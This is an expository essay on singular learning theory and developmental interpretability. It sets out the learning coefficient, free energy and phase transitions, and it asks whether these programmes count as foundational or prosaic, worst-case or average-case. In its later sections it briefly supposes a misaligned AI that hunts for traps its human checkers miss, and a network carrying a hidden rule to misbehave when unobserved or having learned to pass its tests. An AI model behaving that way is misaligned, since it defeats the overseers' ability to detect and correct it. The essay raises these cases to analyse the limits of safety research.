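# Singular learning theory and developmental interpretability: foundational or prosaic, worst-case or average-case?

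## What are the two research programmes, and what do the two dividing lines mean?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how a model learns from data when many different internal settings make it behave identically. Neural networks, the models behind today's AI systems, are of this kind. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed SLT since the late 1990s with students and collaborators. Developmental interpretability is a research programme that began in 2023 and uses measurements from SLT to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Its founders work in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act as people intend, and they hope that knowing how a network developed will help in judging whether it is safe.

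Alignment researchers often draw two dividing lines through their work. The first separates foundational research, which looks for basic theory first, from prosaic research, which takes roughly today's methods of building AI as given. The second separates claims about the average case from claims about the worst case. SLT and developmental interpretability are hard to place relative to either line, in good part because "foundational" has two common meanings and "worst case" has at least four.

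### Two ways of learning from data

In statistics, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. For example, the formula *extra price = w × floor number* predicts how much extra buyers will pay for a flat higher up in a building, and its only parameter is *w*. The loss for a given value of *w* is the average squared error of the predictions when compared with actual sales. Training means changing *w* until the loss is low.

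A neural network differs mainly in having up to billions of parameters, called "weights", instead of one. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients: a network, a dataset, an objective that scores performance, and an update rule. The usual rule is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Dead Directions* (2026) describes a trained network as a single point in a space with one coordinate per weight, and training as a path to that point.

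SLT is mostly about Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over all possible values of *w* instead of settling on one. The distribution before seeing any data is the prior. When data arrive, the probability of each value is multiplied by the probability that value assigned to the data, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. The new distribution is the posterior. For example, suppose *w* has two possible values with equal prior probability. If one assigns each observed sale a probability of 0.8 and the other assigns it 0.2, the posterior split is 80 to 20 after one sale and about 94 to 6 after two. When the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of those probabilities, the multiplying factor after *n* sales is exp(−*n* × loss), so the posterior concentrates on parameters with low loss as data accumulate.

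Gradient descent ends at one point, while the posterior is a probability distribution over all the points. Nothing in the definitions guarantees that gradient descent ends where the posterior is most concentrated. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who did most to bring SLT to alignment, said on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*) that expecting training to show the same jumps as the posterior was a guess to test by experiment, and that no rigorous theory supported it yet.

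### What makes a model singular

We can also write the flat-price formula with two parameters, as *extra price = a × b × floor number*. Its predictions depend only on the product *ab*. If buyers pay 6 more per floor, every point on the curve *ab* = 6 is a perfect setting, including *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *a* = 1, *b* = 6. We can't tell these settings apart, however much data we have.

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) defines a model as regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and its Fisher information matrix is always positive definite. The matrix measures how sharply the model's predictions respond to small changes in the parameters, and "positive definite" means that every small change has some effect. A model that fails either condition is singular. The two-parameter formula fails both, because moving along the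 curve doesn't change any of its predictions.

If height makes no difference to buyers, the right product is 0, and the perfect settings form two straight lines, *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, which cross at the origin. Starting from the origin, raising either *a* or *b* alone leaves the predictions unchanged, but raising both changes them. Geometers call such a crossing a singularity. Much of SLT is about how these points affect learning.

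Neural networks have redundancies of the same sort. Many use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) points out that multiplying a unit's input by a positive α and dividing its output by α leaves the result unchanged. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) counts networks of virtually any architecture as singular. Many models outside AI are singular too, and Watanabe's list includes hidden Markov models and mixtures of bell curves.

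Murfet finds the rescaling trick boring because every network has it everywhere. He is more interested in the fact that some solutions have more freedom than others. In a model with ten parameters, the loss might rise in all ten directions near one solution, but in only eight near a slightly less accurate one. The second solution leaves two directions free, so it takes up more room in parameter space. SLT measures this with the learning coefficient and shows how a Bayesian learner trades accuracy against it.

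As data accumulate, the posterior of a regular model tightens into a bell curve around the best parameter, and much of textbook statistics depends on this. In a singular model, the posterior can instead shift abruptly from one region of parameters to a quite different one once there is enough data. SLT researchers call such a shift a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing, and developmental interpretability began from this idea.

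### From a summit to an organisation

In 2020 Murfet, Wei and colleagues complained in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that SLT had made few inroads into the theory of deep learning, and invited researchers to take it up. They wanted to know why neural networks generalise, that is, why they do well on examples they have not seen. The connection to alignment came later and somewhat by accident, when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel emailed Murfet to ask what SLT might contribute to it. Murfet missed the first email and replied to a later one that he didn't think SLT was useful for alignment, but he changed his mind after reading more. By the middle of 2023 he had outlined an analogy with developmental biology, which studies an organism by following the stages of its growth.

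The two communities met at a summit from 19 June to 1 July 2023, with a week of tutorials streamed from the Topos Institute and then a week of research talks in Berkeley. Lin (2023) announced it in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, writing that understanding the knowledge inside an AI system would not solve alignment on its own, but that real progress would probably need it. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) published the founding statement, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, on 12 July. Mechanistic interpretability, the better-known approach, usually tries to reverse-engineer a finished network. The new programme would follow the network through training, one phase transition at a time. It aimed to detect when the internal structure changes, find which weights the change involves, and relate it to the structures already there. Ideally, developers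 could then step in before a dangerous capability formed, or stop the training run.

All this rests on the conjecture, stated in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, that most of the sudden changes seen during training are phase transitions in SLT's sense. The document also lists ways the programme could fail. Transitions might account for only a small share of the important structure, or they might happen so constantly that no one could sort them. Each one might involve most of the network, making it as hard to understand as the network itself, or the transitions might be too isolated from one another to explain the final model.

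In October 2023 several of the same people founded Timaeus, a nonprofit with a first grant of $142,000. Its announcement described SLT and developmental interpretability separately. The distinction is worth keeping because SLT is a body of theorems, while developmental interpretability is an empirical bet that could fail even though the theorems are true. It borrows from SLT, mechanistic interpretability, statistical physics and biology. A year later Jesse Hoogland, Timaeus's executive director, said in AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024) that the work had split along the same lines, with Murfet and his students working on the theory and Timaeus trying to bring the tools to frontier models.

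Timaeus has since joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team in Resolution, a much larger nonprofit. The newsletter Import AI (2026) covered its launch on 15 June under its original name, Sequent, and over the summer Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* put it at nearly 30 staff. The description of developmental interpretability has stayed fairly steady. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, presents it as the study of the training process itself. In 2023 the working hypothesis was that the growth of a model's abilities can be described in terms of phase transitions, but the review lists this as an open question.

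### Prosaic, and two kinds of foundational

The word "prosaic" comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. In November 2016 he asked what would follow if people built artificial general intelligence (AGI) without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Such a "prosaic AGI" would reproduce human behaviour using techniques similar to existing ones, with much more computing power. Prosaic alignment is the work of aligning such a system.

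Christiano claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%, but he still thought it should be the largest focus of alignment research. He argued that researchers could start immediately, because they could already write code that might produce AGI at sufficient scale, and proposals for aligning it hardly depended on details not yet known. Even if AGI needed new ideas, it would probably share many techniques with prosaic AGI. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believed that nobody could align prosaic AGI and that the only hope was to understand intelligence far more deeply first. Christiano replied that impossibility is very hard to establish, because it requires ruling out every possible solution, and that a convincing demonstration of it would itself be extremely important news.

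So the term describes what the AI will be made of, not how mathematical the alignment work is. A theorem about neural networks can be prosaic work in Christiano's sense. Proponents of SLT accept his premise in a strong form. *SLT for AI Safety*, which Hoogland published in 2025, holds that developers now use the same deep learning methods to align models as to make them more capable, and that the main difference is the training data. "Prosaic" can also mean, more loosely, practical and near-term. Resolution uses this looser sense when it hopes to apply ideas from ambitious theoretical agendas "more prosaically" to existing language models.

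"Foundational" is the more ambiguous of the two labels. In one sense it means the basic mathematics of learning. Simon and colleagues want a theory that starts from first principles of how networks train and makes quantitative predictions that experiments can test, much as mechanics does for moving bodies. The networks this theory would describe already exist. They note that researchers can inspect every weight and every update, so the obstacle is complexity rather than lack of access.

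In the other sense it means the basic theory of agency, and this work is usually called agent foundations. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of an online map of alignment research, describes it as seeking clear concepts and formal accounts of things like agency, optimisation and decision-making. *My research agenda in agent foundations* calls alignment "pre-paradigmatic" and says that researchers do not yet understand even the basic objects they study. One of its questions is how to tell whether a machine learning system contains an agent at all, which a complete mathematical theory of learning could leave unanswered.

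When Murfet first looked into alignment, the writing that made sense to him as a mathematician was by people such as Scott Garrabrant, and it seemed quite distant from statistical learning theory. Garrabrant is now on an agent foundations team at Resolution, where Murfet also works. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team will continue in the spirit of MIRI and create "new theory for understanding minds". Both that team and Murfet's group are correctly called "foundational", but the word gives very little idea of what either does.

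### Average, typical and worst

The second dividing line is easier to state exactly. Here *h(x)* is the harm done in case *x*, and it is never negative.

- An average-case claim bounds the expected harm when *x* comes from a stated distribution. Some cases may be terrible if enough others are fine.
- A typical-case claim bounds the probability of drawing a case whose harm exceeds some threshold. It allows a small share of exceptions and says nothing about how bad they are.
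- A worst-case claim says that *h(x)* stays below the threshold for every *x* in a stated set. Probability doesn't enter into it, so an adversary may pick the case.

If the average delay on a train line is two minutes, then at most one train in ten can be twenty or more minutes late, because otherwise those trains alone would push the average above two. An average-case claim therefore implies a claim about the typical case. But it doesn't identify the late trains, so it can't protect a passenger from someone who knows which they are and books her onto one. A worst-case bound also bounds the average. If no train is ever more than five minutes late, the average delay is at most five minutes, whatever the mix of trains.

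Deep learning theorists have mostly studied the average case. Simon and colleagues say that the work they survey prioritises accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. One of the central SLT results that Murfet and colleagues present averages first over the new inputs a model might receive and then over the datasets it might have been trained on.

### What "worst case" ranges over

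A worst-case claim means nothing until someone names the set, and in alignment people have at least four different sets in mind.

The set usually contains inputs. A lift marked "8 persons, 630 kg" has to hold any load within that limit, even if the passengers all crowd into one corner. For a language model, the matching claim covers every prompt that anyone could type, including prompts meant to make it misbehave.

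Or the set may contain trained models that fit the data. Suppose most people who could pass a particular driving test learned to drive, but one memorised the route, and their score sheets look the same. The worst-case claim is that everyone who could pass this test can drive safely on an icy road. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on other data. It concludes that standard testing is not enough to assure safety.

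Data distributions are a third possibility. A bakery that stocks for ordinary weekdays may cope with any single customer and still run out of bread during a street festival, when the mix of customers changes. In machine learning, no learner's performance can be guaranteed if future data may differ from past data in any way, so a useful claim has to be limited to specified shifts.

Finally, the set may contain ways the world might be. A hiker may pack as though there will be no phone signal, whether or not she expects one, because she wants a plan that doesn't depend on it. Alignment researchers do the same when they assume, for the sake of a problem, that nobody can look inside the network.

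A single claim can be both worst-case and average-case. "Every network that fits this data makes few errors on average" is worst-case over trained models and average-case over inputs, so whether it counts as a worst-case result depends on which of the two is meant.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* in 2021, just after noticing that he had conflated two arguments. He lists several reasons to assume that whatever could go wrong will. The most useful distinction is between assuming this because an opponent is working against you and assuming it because most of the possibilities are bad.

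Suppose that a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten smart people check them for traps. The AI is searching for a trap they will miss, so the risk depends on whether one exists and the AI can find it, even if only a tiny share of possible actions would be disastrous. Training is different because gradient descent doesn't search for harmful networks. If half of the networks it might find were safe, there would be an even chance of getting a safe one. Dangerous networks that could slip through training therefore matter in proportion to how common they are. But once training has produced one, the argument about the misaligned AI applies to everything it does.

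This bears directly on SLT, because a posterior specifies how much probability each kind of network gets. That is relevant information about the pool, but it has no obvious bearing on what a hostile system or a hostile user would do with the resulting network.

Shlegeris's other reasons are about where to spend effort. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know this is usually false, because a method that is secure under that assumption also works in all the milder cases. Someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely may focus on surprisingly bad scenarios because work makes the most difference there. Or there may be a hundred individually improbable ways to fail, and preventing each one is worth some people's time. He adds that people tend to plan too optimistically.

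One reviewer fairly complained that the post reads like a list with no connecting idea. Most of the list can be organized using a suggestion that Shlegeris credits to Mary Phuong, which is to separate the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to work on the cases where they do. If a critic calls a scenario far-fetched, a cryptographer can agree and keep working on it, but anyone who claimed that the pool is mostly bad has to argue about what is in it.

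### Who relies on the labels

These distinctions matter to funders, among others. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, awarded Resolution $160 million for what the organisation calls rigorous and higher-confidence alignment research, with $52 million of it conditional on hiring and computing needs. Resolution uses those words for work ranging from a better scientific understanding of deep learning to asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training procedure approaches a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour as quantities such as data and training time grow. It says explicitly that it does not aim to prove such guarantees for neural networks, only for alignment under assumptions about the training process, so a donor who took "rigorous" to mean "proved safe" would misunderstand what Resolution is offering.

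The labels help newcomers decide what to spend years learning. Algebraic geometry and many experiments on networks prepare someone for SLT, while decision theory and logic prepare them for agent foundations, and the label "foundational" covers both. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* gives the programme's target case as "Worst Case", which could easily lead a student to expect guarantees against an adversary.

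The distinction between worst-case and average-case results matters most to whoever decides whether a system is fit to release. A result averaged over ordinary users' requests can help estimate how many complaints to expect in the first month, but it doesn't guarantee that the safeguards will hold against a user who spends that month looking for a request that breaks them.

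## What do the theorems of singular learning theory state, and for which cases?

All the main theorems of SLT involve the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how much of the parameter space near a model's best parameters performs almost as well. The theorems describe how a Bayesian learner divides its belief among competing solutions and how well it will predict new data. Each formula involves an average, and it takes some care to identify what is being averaged over.

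### How much room a solution has

For each parameter setting *w*, let *K(w)* be its average loss on new data minus that of the best setting. *K* is zero at the best settings and positive everywhere else. Now pick a small tolerance ε and add up the prior probability of every setting with *K(w)* below ε. The total, *V(ε)*, is the volume of near-optimal parameters. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, shows that as ε shrinks to zero,

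V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

Here *c* is a constant, the exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number *m* is the multiplicity. When *m* is 1, the logarithmic factor equals 1. A smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance decreases.

If two parameters, *u* and *v*, have a uniform prior over a square and *K* = *u*² + *v*², the near-optimal settings fill a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε, so λ = 1. If instead *K* = (*u* + *v*)², the near-optimal settings fill a strip along the line *u* + *v* = 0. The strip's width is proportional to √ε and its length hardly changes, so λ = 1/2. Making ε 100 times smaller therefore reduces the disc's area by a factor of 100 and the strip's by a factor of about 10.

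The flat-price formula with two parameters gives a case with a logarithm. If height makes no difference to buyers, *K* is proportional to *a*²*b*², and the near-optimal region is a cross along the two axes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calculates λ = 1/2 and *m* = 2 for *K* = *a*²*b*² on the square from −1 to 1. The arms of the cross thicken towards the middle, so the region shrinks a little more slowly than a strip. Cutting ε from 0.0001 to 0.000001 reduces its area from about 0.224 to about 0.032, a factor of about seven, compared with ten for a strip.

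In a regular model with *d* parameters, the loss rises in every direction like the sides of a bowl, and λ = *d*/2. In Murfet's ten-parameter example, λ is 5 near the solution where the loss rises in all ten directions and 4 near the one where it rises in eight. Twice λ is therefore a kind of effective dimension, but it doesn't have to be a whole number. If a single parameter has *K* = *w*⁴, the near-optimal interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4 and the effective dimension is one half. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* explains why counting the directions in which the loss curves is not a substitute. This loss has no curvature at *w* = 0, so the count would be zero even though the loss depends on *w*. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) interpret λ as the number of bits it takes to specify a parameter with half the excess loss.

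Finding λ for harder models requires algebraic geometry. Hironaka's theorem guarantees a change of coordinates after which *K* is, near each point, a product of even powers of the coordinates. Each coordinate then has the ratio (*h* + 1)/(2*k*), where 2*k* is its power in *K* and *h* is its power in the factor by which the change of coordinates and the prior rescale volume. The smallest ratio is λ, and *m* is the number of coordinates that tie for it. The loss *a*²*b*² is already such a product, and each coordinate's ratio is 1/2, which gives Levine's answer.

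λ depends on the prior as well as the network. Watanabe points out that the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in statistics, vanishes at singularities and makes λ at least *d*/2 in singular models, so a Bayesian learner using it gets no benefit from the singularities.

Mathematicians mostly have to work out λ one type of model at a time. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound that matches the known values for networks with one input but can be too high for networks with more. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives an exact formula for λ in models that fill in a table of ratings by multiplying two smaller matrices. Suppose there are 10,000 users and 20 items, and the matrices allow for ten hidden factors of taste, of which only two matter. The model has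 100,200 parameters, so a regular model of that size would have λ = 50,100, while the formula gives 10,090. For ReLU networks, the paper uses an existing bound, which says that λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that could represent the truth, however large the network in use.

### Free energy and the choice between solutions

The free energy *F* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole dataset, averaged over the prior. Watanabe's best-known theorem gives its size after *n* samples:

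F ≈ nL + λ log n

*L* is the best setting's average loss on those samples. The full formula also subtracts (*m* − 1) log log *n*, which is less than 3 for *m* = 2 even at a million samples. It also has a remainder that stays bounded as *n* grows.

The λ log *n* term follows from the volume law. Relative to the best setting, a setting *w* contributes a factor of roughly exp(−*nK(w)*) to the average. This factor is close to 1 when *K(w)* is well below 1/*n* and close to zero when it is well above, so the average of these factors is roughly *V*(1/*n*), or *n*^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives λ log *n*. In a regular model this becomes (*d*/2) log *n*, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have long used to compare models. SLT's penalty depends on the number of effective parameters rather than the total number.

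The same formula holds for a small region around one solution, with that solution's own loss and its local learning coefficient (LLC). The posterior favours the region with the lowest free energy, so the formula can predict which of two solutions wins. Suppose one is more accurate by 0.001 nats per sample, while the other is simpler, with an LLC lower by 20. (Nats measure differences in log-probability, and a lead of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) After *n* samples the simpler solution leads by roughly

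20 log n − 0.001n

At *n* = 100,000 this is 230 − 100, a lead of 130 nats, which makes the simpler solution more probable by a factor of over 10^56. The lead reaches zero at about *n* = 248,000. At *n* = 1,000,000 the accurate solution leads by about 724 nats.

Developmental interpretability began from this kind of phase transition. The change is abrupt, with the odds going from about 150 to 1 in favour of the simpler solution to 150 to 1 against it over roughly 11,000 samples, or 4% of the data so far. The timing is less certain. If the difference in loss varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, random variation will typically shift the total by about 25 nats at that stage, and the crossover by some 27,000 samples. The bounded remainder can also shift the crossover. Murfet gave a broader caution on AXRP that the lower-order terms are unknown, so the formula alone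 can't establish that such transitions happen in real systems, even toy ones.

If the two solutions are equally accurate, nothing offsets the penalty for the higher LLC, so the odds in favour of the solution with the lower LLC keep growing. In this example, they would grow like *n*²⁰.

### How well the learner predicts

A Bayesian learner can predict by averaging the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability. The loss of this averaged prediction on new data is the Bayes error. Alternatively, it can draw one setting at random from the posterior and use that. The Gibbs error is the average loss over such draws. If *L*₀ is the lowest average loss that any setting achieves on new data, then

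expected Bayes error ≈ L₀ + λ/n

expected Gibbs error ≈ L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

The extra quantity ν, called the singular fluctuation, measures how much the model's predictions for the training data vary across the posterior. For each training example, the log-probability that the model gives to it has a variance across the posterior. Half the sum of these variances, averaged over datasets, approaches ν as *n* grows. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) likens ν to specific heat in physics, which can also be calculated from the size of fluctuations. The geometric meaning of ν is less clear than that of λ. *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (2009), an early statement of ν's role, described its relation to singularity theory as unknown.

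Suppose you estimate the mean of a normal distribution whose variance you already know. This model has one parameter, and λ and ν are both 1/2. The expected loss exceeds the minimum by 1/(2*n*) nats if you average predictions over the posterior, and by twice that, 1/*n*, if you predict using a single random draw from it.

The expected Bayes error after *n* samples is exactly the expected increase in free energy when one more sample arrives. The λ log *n* term in the free energy increases by about λ/*n*, which matches the formula for the error. This isn't a full proof, because the remainder could also change from one sample to the next. Watanabe derives the result separately.

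If the λ/*n* formula holds within each region, a Bayesian learner can favour the worse predictor of the two competing solutions for most of its data. The accurate solution's higher LLC adds 20/*n* nats to its expected loss per prediction, which is less than its 0.001 advantage once *n* passes 20,000. From then on it would predict better on average, but the posterior stays with the simpler solution until about 248,000, because the free energy adds up the losses from predicting every sample in turn and the simpler solution built up a lead of 178 nats in the first 20,000. Levine's claim that the posterior concentrates on the solutions that generalise best is about solutions that all fit the truth exactly, whereas these two have unequal losses.

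### What each result ranges over

| Result | Datasets | Parameters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume law | None involved | Weighted by the prior | ε → 0 |
| Free energy | True for typical datasets | Weighted by the prior and by fit to the data | *n* → ∞ |
| Bayes error | Averaged | Predictions averaged over the posterior | *n* → ∞ |
| Gibbs error | Averaged | Losses averaged over the posterior | *n* → ∞ |

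The table has no column for new inputs because all four results treat them alike. *K* is an average over new inputs, and λ comes from *K*, so a rare input affects λ only through that average. If a network does something terrible on one prompt in a billion, that will barely change *K*.

The free energy formula is a typical-case claim about datasets. However small a share of datasets you exclude, the formula's remainder term stays within some bound on all the others once *n* is large enough. The error formulas are only average-case claims. In the bell-curve example, one dataset in twenty gives an excess Bayes error at least 3.8 times the average, and collecting more data doesn't change that ratio. Someone who has trained on a single dataset therefore can't calculate their own error from λ/*n*, even if they know λ exactly.

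Leave-one-out cross-validation, the usual check, doesn't reveal which datasets are unlucky either. It predicts each example from all the others and averages the losses. Watanabe proves that for a large dataset the excess Bayes error and the excess cross-validation loss, each measured from the best setting's loss, add up to about 2λ/*n*. So when one is above its average, the other is below. On an unlucky dataset, where the learner generalises worse than usual, its cross-validation score is better than usual after adjusting for how well the best setting happens to do on that data. Watanabe counts this as a disadvantage of the method, though the score is right on average.

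The theorems also assume that the *n* samples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that new data come from the same distribution, and that the model's size stays fixed as *n* grows. Levine stresses that the results don't cover inputs unlike the training data, although Watanabe mentions separate work on test distributions that differ from the training one. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) reduces the other conditions to an analytic log density ratio and mild regularity of the parameter set and the prior. The log density ratio compares the true probability of an observation with the model's, and "analytic" means that a power series describes how the ratio varies near each parameter setting.

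Watanabe also requires the variance of the log density ratio to shrink at least in proportion to *K* near the best settings. This always holds if the model is regular or can represent the truth exactly. If a singular model can't represent the truth exactly, the condition can fail, and then the free energy behaves differently. The crossover example depends on this condition, because the simpler solution is by definition not the truth. The theorems don't prove that trained networks meet these conditions.

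None of the results in the table is about one particular network. The Gibbs error comes closest to what machine learning researchers call test error, since it uses one parameter setting at a time, but it still averages over the posterior. Murfet doubted on AXRP that the test error after a single training run is a well-defined mathematical object, though one can ask for its expected value over many runs. Also, *n* is the amount of data, not training time. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, where the theory ranks the solutions for a given amount of data and the optimiser determines when, if ever, training moves from one to another.

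### Bounds that hold for every distribution

Classical learning theory does cover the individual network. Its best-known measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is roughly the largest number of examples that a model can label in every possible way. Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, state the standard result that, with high probability over the dataset, the gap between the error rates on new data and on the training data is at most of order √(VC dimension/*n*) for every parameter setting at once. The bound holds for any data distribution and however the setting was chosen, even if an adversary picked the worst one after seeing the training data.

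So VC bounds are worst-case over distributions and over parameters but average-case over inputs, and they allow for a small share of unlucky datasets.

They also tend to be too loose to be useful. Levine cites the finding that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labelling of *n* points in *d* dimensions. Its VC dimension is then at least *n*, so the permitted gap is about as large as the maximum error rate.

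SLT makes a claim about every distribution that meets its assumptions, but in a weaker sense than distribution-free theory does. A learning curve plots error against the amount of data for one distribution. Bousquet (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, describes distribution-free theory as bounding only the upper envelope of these curves, and the alternative is to describe each curve separately. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of result by their constants, which may depend on the distribution in the second kind. SLT's results are of the second kind, because both λ and the amount of data needed before the formula becomes accurate depend on the true distribution. For any given *n*, there is therefore a distribution for which *n* is too small. If the loss gap in the crossover example were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the simpler solution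 would remain favored until about three million samples.

Wang and Yang have closed part of the distance between the two approaches. Under a condition that limits how much the excess loss can vary, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ over datasets, the posterior's average excess loss is at most a constant times

(λ log n + log(2/δ) + C)/n

This bound holds at finite *n*, and raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% adds only about 11 to the bracket. However, *C* can be enormous, though it doesn't depend on *n*. In the ratings example, λ log *n* is about 116,000 at 100,000 ratings, while the paper limits *C* only to the order of a million times a logarithm. The bound may therefore be uninformative at realistic sample sizes, even though λ is small. The bound also still concerns a posterior. Wang and Yang call this kind of analysis average-case, in contrast to the uniform bounds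 of classical theory.

### The statistical physics of learning

Physicists have studied typical cases of learning for decades, usually with artificial data. In the standard set-up, a teacher network labels random inputs, and a student network of the same design learns from the labels. Physicists aim to calculate the student's typical error exactly instead of bounding it. Some of these calculations rely on the replica method, which is not fully rigorous, though mathematicians have since proved a number of the results.

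Abbara and colleagues compare these calculations with bounds based on Rademacher complexity, a measure related to the VC dimension but tighter, which takes the distribution of inputs into account but allows for any labelling rule. One of their examples is the committee machine, a two-layer network whose output is the majority vote of its hidden units. When data are plentiful, 100 times as much data cuts the bound by a factor of 10 and the student's actual error by a factor of 100. With ten hidden units and 1,000 samples per input dimension, ignoring constant factors, the bound is about 0.12 and the error about 0.01. The bound is higher because it also covers labels that follow no rule, whereas the student learns from a teacher it can imitate perfectly.

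SLT shares concepts such as the free energy and the Gibbs error with this tradition, but it takes a different limit. Watanabe's theorems fix the network and let the number of samples go to infinity, while the physicists increase the number of samples and the number of input dimensions together at a fixed ratio. The physicists' limit is arguably closer to how people train large models, but their calculations need a specific random model of the data. SLT can handle any distribution that meets its assumptions, provided that someone can find λ.

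## How have maps of the field classified them?

Maps of AI safety research differ in where they place SLT and developmental interpretability. A survey from December 2025 lists developmental interpretability as worst-case work. By another map's criteria, developmental interpretability has so far reached only a best-case level. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda includes several questions about SLT, but none in its area for worst-case robustness.

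Most of the disagreement comes from mapmakers attaching the label to different things. They may be labelling the aim of the work (what people could do if it succeeded), its method (what the researchers study and how) or the claim that its results support. These can differ. For example, a smoke detector's aim is to save people from the worst fires, and its method is to sample the air at one point on the ceiling. The manufacturer's claim might be that it goes off within a minute in 95% of test fires. Calling the detector "worst-case" would be right about the aim but wrong about the claim.

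### Ngo's table

In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) wanted to separate research that makes AI systems safer from research that makes them more capable. He thought sorting papers by their effects wouldn't work, partly because effects are hard to predict. Interpretability tools, for example, can help people both inspect a model and get more capable behaviour out of it. He sorted research by two other properties instead.

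One is whether the research focuses on average performance or on rare, serious misbehaviour, especially in situations where a model expects nobody to notice. The other is how far it tries to understand the system. Engineering aims to make things work. Behaviourist science studies how training data and inputs determine behaviour, while cognitivist science studies what goes on inside the network. Ngo took the last two names from psychology, where behaviourists once held that nobody could study inner mental states scientifically. He gives one or more central examples of each combination:

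| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Scalable oversight helps people supervise systems whose work they can't easily check. AI control methods are meant to get useful work safely from an AI that may be hostile.

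SLT isn't in Ngo's table. He says that he left out a lot and that the placements are "inherently subjective", but one of them suggests how he might place SLT. He puts adversarial robustness in the engineering row, despite a good deal of rigorous science on the subject, because the best defences still seem fairly hacky. So a field's row depends on what it has delivered as well as on how its researchers work.

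By that standard, the two programmes belong in different cells. SLT's error formulas describe how well a learner predicts, averaged over inputs, so they are about behaviour. They are closest to optimisation science, and Ngo expects most scientific work on optimisers to help people design better optimisers rather than understand the resulting models. That objection only partly applies to SLT, because λ describes the solutions rather than the procedure that finds them. SLT also makes the kind of precise prediction that Ngo hopes for when he compares future breakthroughs to new theories in physics. But two networks that work in completely different ways can have the same λ, so we can learn little from the theorems alone about what a network is computing.

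Developmental interpretability studies internal structure, so it goes in the cognitivist row. It is closest to mechanistic interpretability, which Ngo puts in the pessimistic column.

Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom-right corner of the map and capabilities research as work near the top-left. SLT's theorems would be directly below scaling, the central example of capabilities research, while developmental interpretability would be next to agent foundations. Sorting by the researchers' goals would give yet another answer, because the same theorem would be statistics if Watanabe proved it and alignment research if Murfet did.

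### Robust or fragile

One reviewer of Ngo's post broadly agreed with him but wanted to replace "worst-case vs. average-case" with "robust vs. fragile". The reviewer complained that it isn't clear what distribution the average is over, and that rare failures can have systematic causes rather than being bad luck. A fragile method works if you can tolerate failures and fix the system after each one until you are satisfied with it, but you need a robust method if even one failure is unacceptable.

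SLT's theorems specify what they average over, so the complaint about unclear distributions doesn't apply to them. But SLT is still open to the point about systematic causes, because a hidden rule such as "misbehave when nobody is checking" barely affects λ if situations where nobody is checking almost never appear in the data.

Whether developmental interpretability is good enough as a fragile method depends on what happens after it misses a dangerous change. Suppose a monitoring tool catches 95% of dangerous changes during training, and one occurs in each of 20 training runs. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Developers can retrain the faulty network and improve the tool if ordinary tests later expose the fault, but they may never find it if the network has learned to pass those tests.

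The reviewer also preferred "gears-level vs. surface-level" to Ngo's distinction between cognitivist and behaviourist science. Research can look inside an algorithm and still be superficial, for instance if it only reports that changing some setting improves performance. A graph of the LLC during training is superficial in this sense until someone identifies the structure that made it rise or fall.

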